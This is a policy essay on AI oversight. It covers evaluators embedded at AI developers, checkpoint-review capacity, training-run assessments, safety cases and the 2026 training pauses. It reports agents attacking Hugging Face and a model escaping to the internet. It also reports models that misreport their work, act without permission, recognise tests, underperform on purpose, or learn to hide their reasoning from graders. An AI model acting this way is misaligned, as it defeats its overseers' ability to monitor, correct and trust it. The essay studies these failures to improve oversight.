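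Anthropic's arrangement is closer to its pledge, but six people is a small team for a company of its size. Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and procedures that supervisors have developed over decades. Krell thinks the number of evaluators should grow as the models become more capable.

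Independence is a problem at both companies, because each chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators must hold no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR probably meets that standard. It takes no payment from developers for its assessments, and it reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it accepts free access to developers' models, and it valued this access at about $400,000 for the six days at OpenAI.

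The commercial firms' independence is easier to question. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, but he also says its role looks much like contract work.

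The companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that works inside several leading developers would be a tempting target for anyone who wanted their secrets, and a serious leak could end the experiment with embedded evaluators. That risk is a good reason to keep architectural details on Anthropic's own computers, but a weaker reason to stop an evaluator who already has checkpoints and source code from talking freely to the people who made them.

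### Leicht's case for government backing

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, agrees that outsiders should work inside the developers but thinks they need government backing. He complains that developers decide whether to invite anyone after an incident, and that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack got only six days and then had to explain everything they had not been allowed to examine.

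He wants officials to be able to send in outside evaluators after an incident to find out what happened and recommend changes. The rest of the time, a few evaluators should stay inside each company, reading its Slack messages and logs, sitting in the cafeteria and asking executives for interviews. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, he wants oversight of the whole company, including its decisions about how to set up training.

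Leicht gives four reasons for using private organisations rather than officials. The government has too few people with the right skills. Several departments are competing to control AI policy, and if one built a team and then lost out to another, the team's expertise might go to waste. Evaluators already know the developers' staff, who might stop talking if someone from an intelligence agency joined the conversation. Finally, he thinks it too intrusive to station officials inside private companies, as the Chinese Communist Party does.

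Leicht would prefer a law, and thinks much of the FRONTIER Act's language could serve as a basis for one, but he doubts that Congress will act in time. As a stopgap, he proposes that the White House call developers and tell them it wants them to admit evaluators. He expects developers to agree because they fear what would happen if they refused. Evaluators who saw an imminent danger could then call an official with the power to intervene. Leicht concedes that this arrangement is not precisely constitutional and that it replaces one objectionable concentration of power with another.

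Under this plan, evaluators still could not stop anything themselves. Officials would learn of a problem sooner but would have to decide what to do about it, much as the NRC did with Davis-Besse. Finding enough evaluators would also be difficult. Leicht thinks METR is closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo some way behind, and he doesn't want the government to rely on a single organisation.

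The obvious objection to embedding evaluators is that developers could capture them. Leicht answers that capture is a bigger problem now, while developers can choose whether to be evaluated at all, and that evaluators can be less agreeable once the government requires evaluation. METR's own reports support his argument. In both the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that concern for its relations with developers had affected its judgement calls.

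But that protection depends on the government's support. Evaluators who owed their access to a phone call from the White House might hesitate to publish something it would dislike, and a later call could remove them. A law that guaranteed access would protect them better.

Leicht also accepts that a mandate would not prevent evaluators from coming to see things as their hosts do. He suggests rotating them between companies and encouraging more organisations to enter the field. His first reason for using evaluators was that the government lacks expertise, but it would need some of that expertise to supervise them. He calls this an open problem, though he thinks overseeing evaluators is easier than overseeing the training of frontier models. He is probably right, because an official could check an evaluator's funding, methods and redactions without knowing how to train a model.

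## Whether reviewers can keep up, and when developers must wait

However good its access, a team of six evaluators can review only as much as its working hours allow. Suppose a developer makes *c* changes a week, each change takes *w* person-days to review, and the team has *T* person-days a week. The team can review at most a fraction *T*/(*cw*) of the changes.

Suppose a team of six reviewers works five days a week, which gives it 30 person-days. If the developer produces 20 checkpoints a week and a proper review of one takes 10 person-days, the team can review three of them, or 15%. Reviewing all 20 would take 40 people.

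Reviews also miss flaws. Suppose a review of a checkpoint finds a given flaw half the time. If only one checkpoint has the flaw, the team has a 7.5% chance (0.15 × 0.5) of picking that checkpoint and spotting the flaw.

A flaw that persists is much easier to catch, because every new checkpoint brings another 7.5% chance. On average, the team will have to wait for 1/0.075, or about 13, checkpoints before it picks one in which it will find the flaw. At 20 checkpoints a week, that takes a little under five days, plus the time for the review. If each evaluator works alone, a review takes two weeks, and the team reports the flaw nearly three weeks after it appeared. If all six work on one checkpoint at a time, a review takes less than two days, and the team reports the flaw after about a week.

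These figures assume that the team picks checkpoints at random, that the flaw is equally visible in each one and, above all, that reviews fail independently. If all three assumptions hold, only about 4% of persistent flaws will escape notice for 40 checkpoints, or two weeks. Suppose instead that the team's methods always find half of all flaws and never find the rest. A single review still has a 50% chance of finding a flaw chosen at random. The team catches the flaws it can find after about seven checkpoints on average, but it never catches the others, however many checkpoints it reviews. The inspectors at Davis-Besse were closer to this second case, because they would not have understood what the rust meant by looking at it again.

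Evaluators can do better than random selection if they can identify the changes that matter, which is the purpose of a tiered scheme. They could also review something other than checkpoints.

### Assessing the whole training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes that outsiders study the later stages of a model's training as well as the finished model. An assessor might look at intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards the developer used, records of the model's attempts, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

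Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides this from the developer. Apollo thinks the final checkpoint can escape detection only if the model is good enough at choosing its moments to do nothing blatantly wrong while people are watching, and its reasoning is too obscure for evaluators to work out what it would do in other circumstances. A model may acquire these properties gradually, so evaluators might detect scheming in an earlier checkpoint.

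Suppose that in the third week of training a model writes in its reasoning that it will please the grader until training ends, and that by the sixth week such remarks have disappeared. An evaluator who has only the last checkpoint can't tell whether the model has dropped this aim or just stopped writing about it, and may not know that the remarks ever appeared. Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this.

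The simplest kind of assessment uses only intermediate checkpoints. The developer can run the assessor's tests on them and return the results, and Apollo thinks developers could start doing this right away. The assessment would be more useful if the assessor could question the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd answers.

A data inspection goes further because the assessor also sees what the model learned from. This matters because a model that cheats in a test may or may not have been rewarded for cheating in training. If one bad dataset taught it to cheat, the developer can remove that dataset, but the problem is much harder to fix if hundreds of tasks each encouraged cheating slightly. Apollo worries that developers under pressure will prefer to blame a single dataset.

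In a process review, the developer hands over a log of its interventions, including what it saw each time and how it responded. Suppose staff notice alarming passages in a model's reasoning and train the model on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after enough repetitions it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide alarming thoughts, even though no single decision looks wrong. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this training is too much.

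OpenAI has already made a related mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the automated graders used in some of the training for recent OpenAI models could see the models' private reasoning. This could teach a model to write reasoning that graders like. OpenAI argued that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. Someone checking what the graders could see might have found the error, which they would have had little reason to suspect from testing only the finished models.

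Training-run assessments would greatly change the capacity calculation. If a run lasts eight weeks, the illustrative team has 240 person-days to assess it. The team could spend 120 of them on the data and the log and still review 12 of the 160 checkpoints, choosing those where the model's behaviour seemed to change. It can also use saved checkpoints to trace a fault. If the fault persists once it appears and the test for it is reliable, the team can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the first faulty one, and repeat. This takes at most eight tests for 160 checkpoints, and the team can then inspect the training data from just before the first faulty one.

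Apollo suggests a pilot much like that last step, in which a developer shares only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Other pilots could use an old training run whose secrets have lost some of their value. Apollo thinks developers can protect bulk data by keeping it on their own machines and limiting how much leaves. An idea that an assessor can remember and repeat in a sentence is harder to protect, and the usual safeguard is a confidentiality agreement.

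Apollo plans to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in persuading people they are necessary. It also acknowledges that nobody has seen a real training run produce a schemer of the kind it fears, which makes it hard to know whether the methods would work. Its four-month assignment at OpenAI should provide some evidence, since OpenAI will, according to Mowshowitz, give it checkpoints, data and records of interventions in training.

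Apollo expects no delay to releases, since its assessors can work while training continues. It suggests keeping the early assessments separate from the release schedule. That makes the idea much easier for developers to accept, but it also lets them release a model before the assessors have finished.

### Automated tests on every checkpoint

Software can test all 20 checkpoints a week unattended. Cursor already runs automated tests before each update to its coding model. People still have to write the tests and investigate the alarms, and investigating can take up much of the team's time. If each checkpoint takes 40 tests, the team gets 800 results a week. If each false alarm takes half a day to resolve, the team spends four of its 30 person-days on them when they make up 1% of results, and 20 when they make up 5%.

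Automated tests work well for known faults. OpenAI built one that gave models very hard security tasks and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That was a large improvement on an important fault, but OpenAI wrote the test only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

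OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed in ways no existing pre-release test had covered. The model was trained to work on one problem for a long time, and the company had let some staff use it. Its persistence gave it more chances to do things it should not. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then let a limited group use the model again.

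Long tasks are awkward to test on every checkpoint, even after someone has thought of them. At 20 checkpoints a week, a new one arrives every eight or nine hours. By the time a two-day test finishes, five more will have appeared.

Models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists findings on models from several developers, including strong signs that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew when it was being tested and evidence that it deliberately underperformed. In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had seen. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test may pass on all 20 checkpoints, so the 20 results provide little more evidence than one. The results are not independent, which is the same problem that greatly reduced the team's chances above.

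The pressure to pass may make matters worse. Apollo reported in July that visible misbehaviour was becoming rarer in leading models, but that the kind of reinforcement learning developers use made models more inclined to seek whatever they believed the grader would reward. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a fixed set of tests, a pass becomes weaker evidence about anything beyond those tests. Evaluators can keep some tests secret and change them, but then they need people to invent new ones.

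### The 30-day wait before a first human trial

A hold point does the opposite by slowing the developer down at a few chosen moments. American drug companies face one before first giving an experimental drug to people.

The company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The FDA then has 30 days to review them. It can block the trial with a "clinical hold" if the risks seem unreasonable or the company has not supplied enough information to judge them. Otherwise, the company may begin the trial after the 30 days.

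Once the FDA has objected, the company has to answer the agency's concerns, and the FDA is supposed to reply within 30 days of a complete answer. But this time silence doesn't count as permission, and the trial must wait until the agency lifts the hold. The FDA can also place a hold on a trial that has already begun.

This hold point comes just before the risk rises sharply. Nobody takes a drug while it is still in the laboratory, and the first trial usually exposes fewer than 100 people to it. A 30-day wait is also short compared with the years of testing that follow.

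AI development has comparable moments, such as starting an unusually large training run, letting a model use tools inside the company, and releasing it. These happen much less often than new checkpoints. The large training runs in METR's study of Anthropic ended a month or two apart. A team of six has nearly 130 person-days in 30 days, so it could spend them all on each run instead of spending 10 on each of a few checkpoints. Outside evaluators have at times had less than a week with a model before its release, and sometimes no time, so a guaranteed month would be a considerable improvement.

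However, AI has no real equivalent of the FDA's list of required evidence. Before letting a drug trial start, a reviewer can compare the planned dose with the dose that harmed animals, but someone reviewing a proposed training run has to predict what the model will learn to do.

### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed something like a hold point for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to safety cases, which are arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

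Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented them as a way for AI developers to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

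In a safety case for a training run, a developer might claim that the model can't reach the internet unnoticed. It would support this by listing every connection between the training computers and the outside world, explaining what blocks each one, and describing how staff had tried to get past the blocks. The reviewer could then challenge any step. Eight days before OpenAI published its proposal, one of its models had reached the internet through a faulty setting in the system that looks up website addresses. If the company had written out the argument beforehand, somebody might have asked who had tested that setting.

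Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* summarises OpenAI's guidelines, which cover how the company checks training data and graders, measures alignment, and contains and monitors the model. Staff are to record dissents and carry out "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone badly wrong and work out why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve. The company should also be able to pause the run and return to an earlier checkpoint.

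Mowshowitz would give the board and ordinary technical staff vetoes too, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He doubts that the whole list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system, but thinks it would be far better than current practice.

Specialists in the older industries have a more basic complaint about AI safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers mostly write them at the end, to show that tests of the finished model found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and pre-release tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins et al. think a safety case should begin with the design and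 continue until the owner retires the system.

OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this criticism by requiring the argument before training continues, when the developer can still change the data, the rewards or the plan. It may still fall short because it concentrates on reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues warn against separate safety cases for separate stages, because a decision in one stage affects the others.

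They also warn of "paper safety", where the document only confirms a decision already made. This is a serious risk when the company has reserved thousands of processors for a run that starts on Monday. Recording dissent should help a little, as would letting an outsider read the argument and say publicly whether it was convincing.

By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases.

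These reviews are hold points, as the FDA's are, but OpenAI itself decides whether it may continue, and it can also rewrite the rules. Its embedded evaluators may give it evidence for its safety cases, but their published agreements don't require their approval before OpenAI continues.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 before it published its proposal. The table lists the main stoppages, and in each case the company made the decision itself.

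| OpenAI's decision | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, described in July | New kinds of failure in internal use | Staff access to the model | – | Limited access, with new tests and monitoring |
| July–August training pause | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller runs first, under stricter controls |
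| Hold on the largest planned run | The attack, and signs that Astra had dangerous cyber abilities | One large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Until August 28 | The run restarted |
| September training pause | A model in training reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Work resumed on October 1, with no live internet access in frontier training |
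| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Poor results in alignment tests | Public release | No new date | OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base |

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by abruptly shutting down a service that its training runs depended on, when it discovered on July 20 that agents had compromised its research systems. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely restart, and gave safety research priority for the new, more secure systems.

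OpenAI's training pause was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products were continuing. Earlier that month, OpenAI had restricted its Astra models further because of their possible cyber abilities. The computing power it gave them fell by about 59% in a week, but other kinds of model received about 17% more, which made up for most of the fall. For example, if Astra had started with 100 processors and the other models with 300, Astra would have lost 59 and the others gained 51, so total use would have fallen by only 2%. Help Net Security concludes that restricting one model may move research elsewhere without slowing AI development overall.

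If Astra was the most dangerous model, the restriction still reduced the immediate risk by moving the processors to weaker models. But anyone who wants a pause to give safety researchers time to catch up would have to account for what the other models were doing.

OpenAI responded to September's incident faster and more broadly. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that a model meant to train without internet access reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to break out of its training systems. After July, it had left a few connections open for tasks such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from,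 according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

OpenAI repaired these faults and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so OpenAI no longer has to rely on each research project to build its own.

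The public learned on October 23 that training had resumed on October 1. OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

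GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case, since OpenAI had finished a release candidate and rejected it. In *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

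Altman's explanation is plausible, and it limits what we can learn from the case. A model that lies about its work and oversteps its instructions is a bad product as well as a risk, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but the safety team distrusted. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a mild example, and OpenAI released it. Still, OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found a fault before the public did, and the company acted on the results less than a month after its previous big release.

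Anthropic also stopped some work that summer. It said on August 31 that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

### What waiting costs

OpenAI says its new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) compares this to setting aside a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates the amount unless the cluster runs only monitored models. If those models use half the cluster, monitoring them takes additional computing equal to 10% of the cluster.

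Idle hardware could cost more. If 100,000 processors rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 11 days costs about $53 million. But OpenAI's August figures show that a developer can often reassign processors to other work. A hold point should cost even less if the company knows about it in advance, because staff can prepare the safety case while an earlier run is finishing.

The delay itself may be the bigger drawback. If a developer has to wait ten days before its main training run, ten before internal deployment and ten before release, each model arrives a month later. The developer can still release models as often as before if it works on others in the meantime, but customers lose a month's use of each improvement. That may matter a great deal if the improvement helps doctors or security researchers.

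Waiting also delays what a developer learns from use. OpenAI discovered the long-running model's failures when staff used it, and says the experience reinforced the value of releasing systems in stages and improving them along the way. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued against this approach in *The Atlantic* in October. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he thinks learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI developers should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

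Both sides have a point, and much depends on how bad the first failure could be. OpenAI could take the long-running model away from its staff and try again, so learning from use was reasonable there. Hugging Face could not undo the attack on its systems. A hold point before wider access, followed by a small trial that the developer can stop, allows some learning from mistakes while they still do little harm, much as drug trials do.

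### Rivals who do not wait

A developer that waits alone may lose customers, staff and influence to one that doesn't. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it withdrew the promise in February 2026. It based its argument partly on what would happen if one developer paused for safety while others carried on. Such a pause may leave the least careful developer leading the field.

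OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, and Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was now far enough ahead to hold back too. He suggested that it release nothing larger than its small Haiku model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its top models or somebody else caught up. He advised against announcing this, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law.

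An 11-day pause doesn't seem to have ruined OpenAI, so competition is a poor excuse for refusing short waits. It is a better reason to refuse a six-month pause, which neither company has tried. The most reliable answer is to require every developer to wait at the same points, which keeps them in roughly the same order and avoids the antitrust problem. When Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards, OpenAI replied that it was open to policies covering the whole industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. Neither such policies nor the standards body would bind a developer abroad, and a voluntary body can't force a member to wait.

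### When the reviewer says nothing

A review period needs a rule for what happens if it ends before the reviewer has finished. Under the FDA's rule, the trial may begin. This protects companies from an agency that is slow or would rather avoid a decision, and it requires officials to give a reason for stopping a trial.

Silence from the reviewers may mean only that nobody has read the documents. A team with 130 person-days in a month can study one safety case closely. If four developers file in the same month, the team can give each about 32 person-days, or study one closely and let three through unread. A developer might learn to file when the reviewers are busy.

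Requiring explicit approval would prevent this, but then a backlog could stop the whole industry, and reviewers under pressure might approve cases they had barely read. A sensible rule would probably depend on how easily the developer can undo the step. Steps that are easy to undo, such as starting a medium-sized run on isolated computers, could go ahead after 30 days without a response. The developer could have to wait for explicit approval before giving a model live internet access or releasing it to the public. The rule could also copy the FDA's treatment of trials on hold, so that silence no longer counts as permission once a reviewer has raised a serious objection.

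OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms already makes a pause the default unless staff can show the alarm is false. This is practical because a mistaken pause does little harm and staff can reverse it quickly.

### When AI speeds up development

AI may make all these calculations worse by speeding up development. OpenAI's researchers now run several AI agents at once, and Help Net Security reports that these agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work. If the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic meant twice as many checkpoints, the illustrative team of six would review 7.5% of them instead of 15%. Reviewers would have twice as much to examine, and a fixed 30-day wait would hold up twice as much progress, so developers would have more reason to resist it.

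Reviewers can use AI too. If it halves the time each review takes, the team is back to 15%. During an 11-day pause, OpenAI's agents found weaknesses that its staff had missed, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. But people would still have to check the results, because METR's investigators found that the agents they used at OpenAI were unreliable.

Reviewers would also need a computing budget that matches that of the developer's researchers. Among OpenAI researchers who use coding agents, the median uses more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. Six evaluators spending at the higher rate would need about $10.5 million for 250 working days. A leading developer could easily afford that, but METR relies on donations and free access to the models it assesses. If the developer supplies the computing power, it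 can also limit how fast the evaluators work. An access agreement could prevent this by guaranteeing evaluators a share of the computing power and increasing that share when the developer's researchers use more.
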